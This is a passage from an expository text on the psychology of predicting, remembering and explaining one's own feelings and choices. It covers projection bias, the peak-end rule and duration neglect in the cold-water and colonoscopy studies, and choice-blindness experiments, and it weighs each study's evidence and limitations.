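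Students who knew that they could not change their minds may have chosen more carefully, which could also explain this result. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or fourth choice. They learned whether they could exchange the poster only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, only those who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. Forecasters again expected no difference.

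When Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster study to other students, most said they would prefer the one that allowed an exchange. An observer who acted on this preference would let people exchange their posters, and they would end up liking them less.

These students may not have been making a mistake. The study measured how much people liked a poster, and someone may want to keep her options open for other reasons, including the chance that she has chosen badly. Being able to return the poster helps her a lot if she comes to hate it, and does her little harm if she likes it. The samples were also small, and only 29 students in the poster study reported their actual feelings. The students' rankings were also a rough guide to what they wanted, since 22 of the 60 chose the poster they had ranked fourth over the one they had ranked third.

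### Predicting from the present state

Focalism and immune neglect are mistakes about what will happen after an event. People can also predict wrongly because they are hungry, cold or frightened at the time. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) propose that people show projection bias, meaning that they foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far.

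In their model, u(c, s) is the utility of consuming c in state s, where a state might be hunger, addiction or being used to a higher income. A person who is now in state s′ predicts her utility in a future state s as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, she predicts her tastes correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes they will not change.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a shopper when she is hungry and 2 when she is sated, and her α is 0.5. If she shops hungry for a day when she will be sated, she predicts that the snack will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. At a price equivalent to 4, she buys it, though it will be worth only 2 to her. If she shops after lunch for a day when she will be hungry, she predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. At a price equivalent to 8, she turns down a snack that would have been worth 10.

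Unlike focalism and immune neglect, projection bias can cause errors in either direction. It can make people underestimate a future craving, or overestimate how bad a lasting condition will be because they don't allow enough for getting used to it.

Read and van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 by asking office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. They knew which of these times the snack would arrive. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

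| | Will be hungry | Will be sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, but their current hunger also affected their choices, even though it would be gone by the time the snack arrived. If we assume that workers whose present and future states matched showed their true preferences, then 26 percent is the correct figure for people who will be sated. The figure for workers who were hungry when they chose but would be sated later was 16 points higher. The two matched groups were 52 points apart, so this would correspond to an α of about 0.3 (16/52). The same calculation for workers who were sated when they chose but would be hungry later gives about 0.4. These estimates are rough, since percentages of people are not utilities. Hunger is a good test because everyone has plenty of experience of it,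 so the error can't be due to unfamiliarity.

Loewenstein and colleagues name one possible exception to their rule. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time. People would then be mispredicting the direction of the change, which the formula does not allow for.

### Buying in the wrong weather

For a purchase that lasts, the error is multiplied by the number of days of use. If a good lasts D days, is worth m on an average day and is worth m₁ today, its true total value is D × m, but a buyer with projection bias expects

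D × [m + α(m₁ − m)].

A convertible that will last 1,000 days might be worth 5 a day on average, but 9 on a sunny day and 1 on a wet one, so its true value is 5,000. With an α of 0.5, a buyer values it at 7,000 on a sunny day and 3,000 on a wet one. If the price is 6,000, she buys it on a sunny day and ends up 1,000 worse off.

Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias leads people to buy too much on average when they have repeated chances to buy and undoing a purchase is harder than making it. A shopper with only one chance to buy would be as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most shoppers can come back another day, and one sunny day is enough to lead them to a bad purchase.

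In 2007, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang looked for this error in catalogue orders for cold-weather items. Customers were more likely to return an item if the weather had been colder on the day they ordered it. A 30°F (about 17°C) drop in that day's temperature raised the probability of a return by about 4 percent. The effect is small: if customers normally returned 20 items in 100, they would return 20.8. Returns are especially useful evidence because most purchase records don't show whether the buyer later changed her mind.

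In 2015, Busse and colleagues studied more than 40 million car sales in the United States. They found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase, although buyers typically keep a car through several winters and summers. They considered various rational explanations and concluded that none fully accounted for the pattern. Projection bias would explain it, but so would salience, because a sunny day draws attention to a convertible's advantages.

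The field evidence therefore shows more clearly that passing conditions influence choices than why they do. Whatever the reason, the sale of a convertible in June partly reflects the weather, so it is an imperfect measure of the buyer's lasting taste for convertibles.

### Correcting the forecast

The diary exercise is a natural remedy for focalism, but it makes forecasts milder, which improves them only if they were too extreme. A fan who already expected too small an effect would make a less accurate forecast after completing it.

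Broadening people's attention may also fail when the stakes are highest. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a wide range of exercises to get healthy people to think beyond a serious illness when predicting patients' quality of life. Their predictions were already lower than patients' own reports, and the exercises lowered them further. Perhaps thinking about ordinary activities reminded people of everything the illness might prevent. Prompting them to think about how they would adapt did bring their predictions closer to the patients' reports. A remedy apparently has to match the cause of the error, and someone making a decision will rarely know the cause.

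People can avoid some errors without predicting their feelings any better. A shopper who knows that she buys too much when hungry can eat first, and a car buyer can wait for a cloudy day. Rules that require a delay before certain purchases use the same idea. A right to return a purchase also gives the buyer time to cool off, but Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that it may keep her from growing fond of what she bought. In that respect, waiting and then making a final purchase is better than buying at once with the right to return.

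### Asking someone who has been there

Another remedy is to ask someone who has experienced the event instead of imagining it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In one experiment, undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about their date, while others knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with that person. Those with the other student's report predicted their enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, on reactions to being evaluated by a peer, had the same result. Yet the participants believed that information about the event would lead to the more accurate prediction.

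The experiments were small, with 25 participants in the first and 88 in the second, and the events were brief. Two later papers, both from 2015, reached similar conclusions, but neither is an independent replication because Gilbert and Wilson are authors on both. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, in *Predicting what we will like*, concluded that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. Lee, Wilson and colleagues reported that people in different cultures are similar in ignoring others' opinions.

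Other people's reports predict a person's own enjoyment better when people differ less. Suppose that people's enjoyment of an experience varies independently around a common average, with a standard deviation of σ. A single stranger's report will typically miss by about 1.4σ (the square root of 2, times σ), because both people may be unusual. The average of many reports will miss by only about σ. Even one report is therefore valuable when reactions vary little, as they may for a painful medical procedure, but people may do better to trust their own imagination when tastes vary more, as they may for experimental music.

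The woman choosing between two flats could use this method by asking several tenants in each building how happy they are. She should include newer tenants as well as long-term ones, since people who hated the commute have probably moved out before long. She should also ask how they feel now, on an ordinary weekday, because a former tenant looking back on her year in the large flat can only report what she remembers.

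## How well do people remember and report what they felt?

People usually decide whether to repeat an experience by remembering how it felt. They can remember whether a holiday was good or bad, but their memories are a poor record of the total pleasure or pain in an experience. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense and final moments. They also give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect.

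These habits could mislead someone, as in this invented example. A woman holds her hand in cold water for 60 seconds, and her pain stays at 8 out of 10. Later she repeats the 60 seconds, then keeps her hand in for another 30 while the pain falls steadily from 8 to 5. The pain in those last 30 seconds averages 6.5, so they add 6.5 × 30 = 195 to her total pain.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
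| Length | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 480 | 675 |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8 | 6.5 |
| Average over the whole trial | 8 | 7.5 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, but it is better by the peak-end rule. It also seems better to someone who remembers only the average level of pain. So if a participant prefers the long trial, we can conclude that she is not adding up her pain over time, but not that she is following the peak-end rule.

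### An extra half-minute in cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration neglect in retrospective evaluations of affective episodes*, describe temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of misery to an experience should make it worse overall and adding moments of pleasure should make it better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would violate this principle when choosing for themselves.

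In one trial, 32 male students in California held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. During both trials, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The researchers varied which trial came first, then told the students to expect a third and asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat.

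Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, though anyone trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the short one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people made the same choice. The dial readings from the first experiment help explain why. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points during the final half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

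On average, the students judged the relative durations of the trials correctly, so forgetting how long the trials lasted was not the main cause. Six students thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. But the students made little use of what they knew about duration. Their choices correlated 0.80 with their judgments of which trial had been more uncomfortable overall, and only 0.16 with their judgments of which had lasted longer. On average, they wrongly remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that these students would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if someone had offered them a dry towel.

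### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found similar patterns in 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) and 133 having lithotripsy (which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones). The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged their total pain. These judgments correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and with the pain in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

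In that study the researchers did not control how the procedures ended, so patients with painful endings may have differed in other ways. To address this, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 outpatients to the usual procedure or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it.

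| | Usual procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Remembered total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients given the gentler ending remembered the procedure as less unpleasant by half a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in return rates, over a median of 5.3 years, could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found. The adjusted odds of returning were 41 percent higher with the gentler ending (confidence interval 2 to 96 percent). Some patients also had no medical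 need to return.

This trial supports the claim that endings affect memory, but unlike the cold-water result, it does not show people preferring more pain to less. The patients with the gentler ending probably did not suffer more than the others. Their procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average, and their average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average length gives a rough total of 97 for them and 99 for the others.

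It also casts doubt on how special the peak and the end are. Patients' ratings of total discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their pain in the last three minutes (0.33). The correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10.

### Do peaks and ends add anything to the average?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the most comprehensive review so far, combined 174 effect sizes from studies of remembered experiences. People's feelings at the peak and end of an experience correlated 0.58 with their later evaluations of it (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while its duration had almost no effect. Their feelings at the start or at the least intense point predicted the evaluations less well, but the simple average of their feelings predicted them about as well as the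 peak and end did.

These results are strong evidence of duration neglect, but a high correlation for peaks and ends does not prove that people give them special weight. Someone who was happy for most of a month probably also had a high peak and a good last day. To find out whether people overweight these moments, researchers have to check whether peaks and ends improve a prediction that already includes the average.

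Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did this with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants received four or five short surveys a day asking how happy they felt, and together they completed over 130,000. At the end, they answered one or two questions about their happiness. The table shows how much of the variation in these final answers each person's average explained, and how much it explained when combined with the person's best and last moments.

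| Question at the end | Average only | Average, best and last moments |
|---|---|---|
| How happy they are in general | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| How happy they felt over the past four weeks | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What their average survey answer had been | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the question about happiness in general. Peaks and ends had somewhat larger effects when the researchers used a person's best and last weeks instead of single moments, but a whole week overlaps heavily with the four-week average. The peak-end rule may work better for a short episode with a clear ending, such as a medical procedure, than for a month of ordinary life. People's memories of everyday happiness seem to follow their average feelings fairly well, with a small extra influence from the best and most recent times.

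The participants did, however, remember being happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more anxious, by between 0.67 and 1.20 standard deviations depending on the question. Happier evenings cannot be the whole explanation, even though the surveys arrived only during the day, because the participants also overestimated when the researchers asked them for the average of their own survey answers.

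People also misremember how satisfied they were with their lives years earlier. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used large national surveys to compare people's memories of their past life satisfaction with the answers they had given at the time. On average, respondents understated how satisfied they had been and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Currently happy respondents tended to exaggerate their improvement, and unhappy ones their decline. People seem to infer their past satisfaction partly from how they feel now, much as projection bias leads them to predict their future tastes from their present ones.

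### From memory to the next choice

These errors matter partly because people use their memories to make decisions. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) followed 41 students through a holiday to see which feelings predicted whether they would want to repeat it. The students predicted their feelings beforehand. During the trip, handheld electronic devices prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt. They described the holiday again a few days and four weeks after it ended. About a week later, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again.

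Students whose reports during the trip were more positive were more eager to repeat it. But once the researchers accounted for how the students remembered the trip, neither their predictions nor their reports during it helped to predict how eager they were. What they had felt seemed to influence their eagerness only through what they remembered. They also misremembered their feelings, recalling both pleasant and unpleasant ones as stronger than they had reported on the trip.

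The sample is small, and Wirtz and colleagues measured whether students wanted to go again, not whether they booked another trip. The students also rated their memories and their wish to go again within about a week of each other, long after the reports they made during the trip, so a passing nostalgic mood could have raised both ratings. Still, the result agrees with the cold-water experiment, in which students nearly always chose to repeat the trial they remembered as easier.

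Memories can also bias forecasts of new events. In a 2005 study, Carey Morewedge, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some travellers on a subway platform to recall any occasion when they had missed a train, and others to recall the worst one. The two groups described similarly bad experiences, which suggests that the worst occasion is often the first to come to mind. But the travellers asked to recall any occasion predicted that they would feel worse about missing that day's train than the other group did. Those asked for their worst experience knew that it was unusual and could allow for that.

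Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* that people often fail to notice such mistakes because their expectations, choices and memories agree with one another. In the spring-break study, the students' expectations predicted their memories even after the researchers accounted for how the students had felt during the trip. Supporters of both candidates in the 2000 US presidential election overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, yet they later remembered feeling much as they had predicted. The woman in the large flat might likewise remember her year as close to the 8 she predicted.

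### What is a rating supposed to measure?

Leaving duration out of a rating is not always a mistake. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, give the example of a colleague who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was. If you spent two weeks there and enjoyed each day slightly more than usual, you would mislead her by answering "wonderful" because the days added up to a lot of pleasure. She wants to know what the place is like so she can decide whether to go and for how long. For our own use, too, it is more practical to remember that a place was pleasant and decide later how long to stay than to remember the total pleasure and have to divide it by the length of the last visit.

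If this is right, people should pay more attention to duration when they make decisions than when they give ratings. Ariely and Loewenstein tested this with unpleasant noises lasting between 10 and 22.5 seconds. Some students heard the noises one at a time and rated how annoying each was overall. Others heard each noise and chose whether to listen to it again or to a standard noise. The students who made choices paid more attention to duration than those who gave ratings. In other research that Ariely and Loewenstein cite, people demanded more money to endure painful cold for longer.

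Anyone who uses ratings to infer what people want therefore needs to know what the ratings measure. A traveller who gives a day trip 9 out of 10 and a two-week holiday 7 may well have enjoyed the holiday more in total, and she might choose it if she could repeat only one of them.

This argument cannot explain the cold-water result, because those students chose between two trials they had just experienced. But Ariely and Loewenstein point out that even this choice does not prove duration neglect. Someone could add up all her pain and then add the last change, which is positive if the pain was getting worse and negative if it was easing. If her pain goes 2, 5, 8, the sum is 15 and the last change is +3, which makes 18. If it goes 2, 5, 8, 4, the sum is 19 and the last change is −4, which makes 15. She prefers the longer episode because it ends with an improvement, even though she counts every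 moment in full.

Kahneman and colleagues thought duration could matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and they described duration neglect as a failure to use information, not an inability to use it. The research as a whole fits this modest claim. People can take duration into account and often do when a choice makes it obvious, but they tend to leave it out when they look back on a single experience.

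### Is a good ending worth having?

A person who prefers a better ending may be showing what she values. Most people would choose a course of dental treatment in which the pain falls from 5 to 2 over one in which it rises from 2 to 5, although the total pain is the same. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argued that the value of a life depends partly on how its events are related, so adding up the good and bad moments is not enough. Early hardship that leads to later success may make for a better life than the same amount of hardship after early success. *Life's Value and Memory's Imperfections* suggests that some hard experiences, such as running a marathon or writing a book, gain their meaning only when they are over.

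The rule of adding up momentary feelings, described earlier, excludes this because it makes order irrelevant. Someone who would run another marathon despite hours of discomfort may remember the discomfort accurately and still think the race was worthwhile. An observer who treated her choice as a memory error would be judging it by a standard she does not hold.

But this defence does little to justify the students' choices in the cold-water experiment, because half a minute in slightly warmer water does not give meaning to the minute before it. In their comments, the students mentioned no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and on average they remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. After comparing the lengths of the trials, one student muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense".

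A less unpleasant memory can also be worth some extra pain because of its practical effects. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as less unpleasant may dread the next one less and be more willing to have it, which could save her life. Kahneman and colleagues saw a problem for informed consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only purpose was to improve their memory of the procedure, yet if they experienced both versions, most would probably ask for the longer one again. We normally trust a choice more when the person has tried both options, but here the experience produces the faulty memory she bases her choice on.

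### Can people report what they feel now?

These studies all compare memories with reports people gave at the time, so they assume that the earlier reports are more accurate. Good evidence supports this assumption for strong, simple sensations. In the cold-water experiment, warming the water by about one degree lowered the students' discomfort ratings by 2.65 points on average, so the dial readings clearly responded to the change in temperature. But about a third of the students reported little or no relief, and the dial alone can't show whether they felt none or failed to notice it.

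Moods are harder to report than pain. In *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued that people may be seriously mistaken about their feelings even while having them. He was especially concerned about moods and background states, such as mild anxiety or tension, which can affect people all day without their noticing. Eric Schwitzgebel went further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people often misjudge their current conscious experience even when they attend to it carefully. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, and he thinks about it and sincerely but wrongly denies it.

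Momentary reports may still be useful despite these arguments. Averaging dozens of reports from each person, as Wirtz and colleagues did, largely cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that always go in the same direction. If people regularly overlook mild anxiety, for example, their average reported anxiety will be too low however many times a day a researcher asks.

People remember more anxiety than they reported at the time, which Scharbert and colleagues interpret as exaggeration in hindsight. That is probably right for most people, because they also overestimated their own average answers. But some participants may have recognised only later that they had been tense all month, and their memories would then be more accurate than their daily reports. Researchers would need evidence that does not depend on introspection to tell these cases apart, such as observations by people who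 live with the participants.

For most practical purposes, averaging many momentary reports is still the best available way to measure experienced utility. This method is most trustworthy for feelings people readily notice, such as pain, and least trustworthy for feelings they have got used to. The woman in the large flat may no longer notice how tense her commute makes her. Asking her seven times a day how she feels would give a precise average of her answers but could still miss the tension.

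## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

If we ask the woman in the large flat why she took it, she will probably have an answer, such as the extra space. People explain their choices easily and confidently, but their explanations are sometimes wrong. Sunshine on the day she viewed it may have influenced her more than the space did.

People can be wrong about what caused a choice, forget what they chose, or not know what they prefer, and these are three different failures. A woman who chose a large flat may have no idea that sunshine influenced her, yet remember her choice perfectly and know that she prefers the large flat. Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about what caused their choices, and that they often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another. The evidence that people don't know their own preferences is much weaker.

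### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. He may well be right, but only because his theory about parties is right. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, think people more often lack self-knowledge because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they push unwanted thoughts out of mind (repression).

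In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

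People also reported influences that the researchers could not detect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. They rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet, but 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

If people explain themselves using general theories, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They measured each fact's true effect by comparing the judgments of women who had read it with those of women who had not. The women also reported how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the application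 guessed how such facts would influence them.

| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of women's reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials matter, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other judgments, both groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

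The close match between the women and the observers is good evidence that people draw on shared theories. But each correlation is based on only five points, one for each fact, so we can learn little from a figure such as 0.11. The researchers also averaged the reports before comparing them, so if a woman knew that she cared unusually little about spilled coffee, the comparison would not have shown it.

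Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show that people can never report such processes accurately.

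### Was position really the reason?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a fair test of self-knowledge must meet four conditions. Researchers should ask about the information the person was actually using, ask as soon as possible, provide good recall cues, and keep embarrassment and guesses about the experimenter's wishes from distorting the answers. They think the stocking experiment fails the first condition.

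Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is at least as good as the last, prefer this one". Since the pairs are identical, she will end up choosing the right-most. She is judging quality, and position affects her choice only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

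This is a plausible account of how the shoppers chose, but nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Even if they were judging quality, they were wrong to think that the last pair was better. The experiment also gave them no good reason to prefer any pair, so it may reveal little about how well people report their reasons when they have some. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, likewise argues that sceptical readings are wrong about what the shoppers should have been able to introspect.

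The shopper's failure to notice the effect of position matters little to someone trying to learn what she wants. If she found out about it, she would probably not say that she values stockings on the right. "Quality" poorly explains why she took that pair and not another, but it may accurately describe what she wants from stockings. An observer who ignored her explanation and concluded from her choice that she likes things on the right would make a worse mistake than she did.

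Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence that unconscious influences matter much in decisions. Researchers who replied in the journal were divided. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence is only as good as the measures of awareness, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated it. Others objected to treating decisions as conscious until someone proves otherwise. Ogilvie and Carruthers pointed out that even an accurate report may describe something the person worked out after deciding. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell accepted that many tests of awareness have this problem, and that it is hard to show that what people report caused their decision.

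### Defending the wrong photograph

In most of these studies, researchers can show that a group's explanations are wrong, but not that any particular person's is. The shopper who took the right-most stockings might have taken them in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way round this by using a card trick:

1. The experimenter shows the participant two photographs of women's faces. Behind each photograph is a hidden card with the other face on it.
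2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original photograph with his sleeve. The participant now has the face she rejected.
4. She picks up the card, and the experimenter asks why she chose that face.

Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched the faces in three of them. The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants, who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. That left 354 switched trials. Participants showed signs of noticing the switch during only 46 of these trials, or 13 percent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

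Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and then explained the trick. Participants who said they had noticed something like it could pick out the photographs they thought had been switched. The researchers counted these trials as detected too, even if the participant also picked out unswitched photographs. By this generous count, participants detected at most 26 percent of the switches.

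Once people notice one switch, they watch for others, so the researchers repeated the analysis without any trials that came after a participant's first detection. This lowered the detection rate further. In an earlier computer version, in which 22 people each saw five switches, the rate depended heavily on how detections were counted.

| What the researchers count | Result in the computer version |
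|---|---|
| All switches detected | 32% |
| Switches detected, leaving out trials after a person's first detection | 20% |
| People who detected at least one switch | 13 of 22 (59%) |

The stricter count is also biased, because it discards more trials from observant people than from inattentive ones. Suppose one person notices all five switches and another notices none. Together they noticed half the switches, but the stricter count keeps one trial from the first person and five from the second, so it gives a detection rate of one in six. Choice blindness is common by any of these measures, but it would be wrong to say that four fifths of people never notice.

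Participants were no better at noticing switches between faces that other people had rated as dissimilar, so they were not simply confusing similar faces. They noticed more switches when they could take as long as they liked to choose. In another computer version, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing. Of the participants who noticed nothing in the card version, 84 percent said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a switch.

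Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so their explanations cannot be true accounts of the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. They evidently still had some trace of their original reasons. Many explanations were too general to tie to either face.

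People explained switched and unswitched choices with about equal detail, emotion and confidence, so we can't tell true explanations from false ones by how confident they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people may be making up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. The results are also consistent with a person reporting her reasons accurately when she holds the right picture and inventing them only when she holds the wrong one.

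### From faces to jam, morals and votes

The researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, and the participants had nothing at stake, so many may have had only a slight preference. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) tried a similar trick on shoppers. After shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample what they believed was their choice and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* later extended the method to investments and pensions.

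People can also fail to notice when their answers to moral questions have been reversed. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements on a paper survey, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. A participant who had agreed with a principle now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two. Many went on to argue coherently for the view they had just rejected.

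In a study published in 2013, Hall, Johansson and colleagues used a similar method during a Swedish election campaign. They altered people's answers to questions that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, placing each person in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent of participants accepted the resulting summary of their political position. Afterwards, as many as 48 percent seemed willing to consider switching coalitions. Considering a switch during an interview is much easier than voting for the other side, so this figure does not show that half of voters have no settled loyalty.

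As with the faces, the moral and political results depend on how one counts. The 69 percent is the share of people who missed at least one change, while the 22 percent is the share of altered answers that people detected.

These experiments are mainly evidence about whether people keep track of their choices. To notice a switch, a participant has to remember what she chose, compare it with what she now sees, and trust her memory when the two differ. People rarely need to do this, because photographs and answers on paper do not normally change. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the switches at once if the task had been to look for them.

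Claire Petitmengin and colleagues showed in 2013 that people can often recover the lost information. They repeated the face experiment, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected the switch in 80 percent of these cases. The interview may also have made them more alert to something being wrong, but it could hardly have helped so much if they had kept no record of the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues accept that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware with the right kind of attention.

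### Can a false report become a real preference?

In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether participants who defend the wrong face later go back to their original preference. They had people choose from the same pairs again. Those who had received the face they rejected, and had accepted it as their choice, became more likely to choose that face the second time.

Political opinions can shift in the same way. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues reported two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in which they altered people's answers about political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their answers had moved towards the false ones. The shift was considerably larger when the researchers had asked people to give arguments for the altered answers than when people had only confirmed them.

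The participants may have had real preferences before the experiments that then changed, as preferences can when someone hears a new argument. In this case, the participants gave the arguments themselves. Some may also have remembered the altered answer and repeated it to be consistent. The experiments show that a person's beliefs about her past choices can influence what she prefers next. If the flat-hunter's estate agent convinced her that she had always cared most about space, she might come to care about it more.

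Asking people to justify a choice can strengthen the preference that the choice seems to reveal, even when the choice was recorded incorrectly. This makes it harder for an observer to learn what people prefer from their choices.

### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

The tricks test people in unusual situations. A more direct test of everyday self-knowledge is to ask people how much each feature mattered to them, then compare their answers with a pattern fitted to many of their choices. In the simplest model, a person scores each option by

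V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the option's rating on one feature and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. She then chooses the option with the higher V.

Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.8 and quiet a weight of 0.2. A home rated 5 for size and 2 for quiet scores 4.4, and one rated 3 for size and 5 for quiet scores 3.4, so she takes the first. If she then says she weighted the two features equally, those weights would give the homes scores of 3.5 and 4.0, which implies she should have taken the second.

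*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with large online samples of Americans. Participants made 100 choices between hypothetical homes or real films, each described by nine features, and then reported the weights they had used. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature. This mattered because only 40 percent of participants weighed all the features as in the formula.

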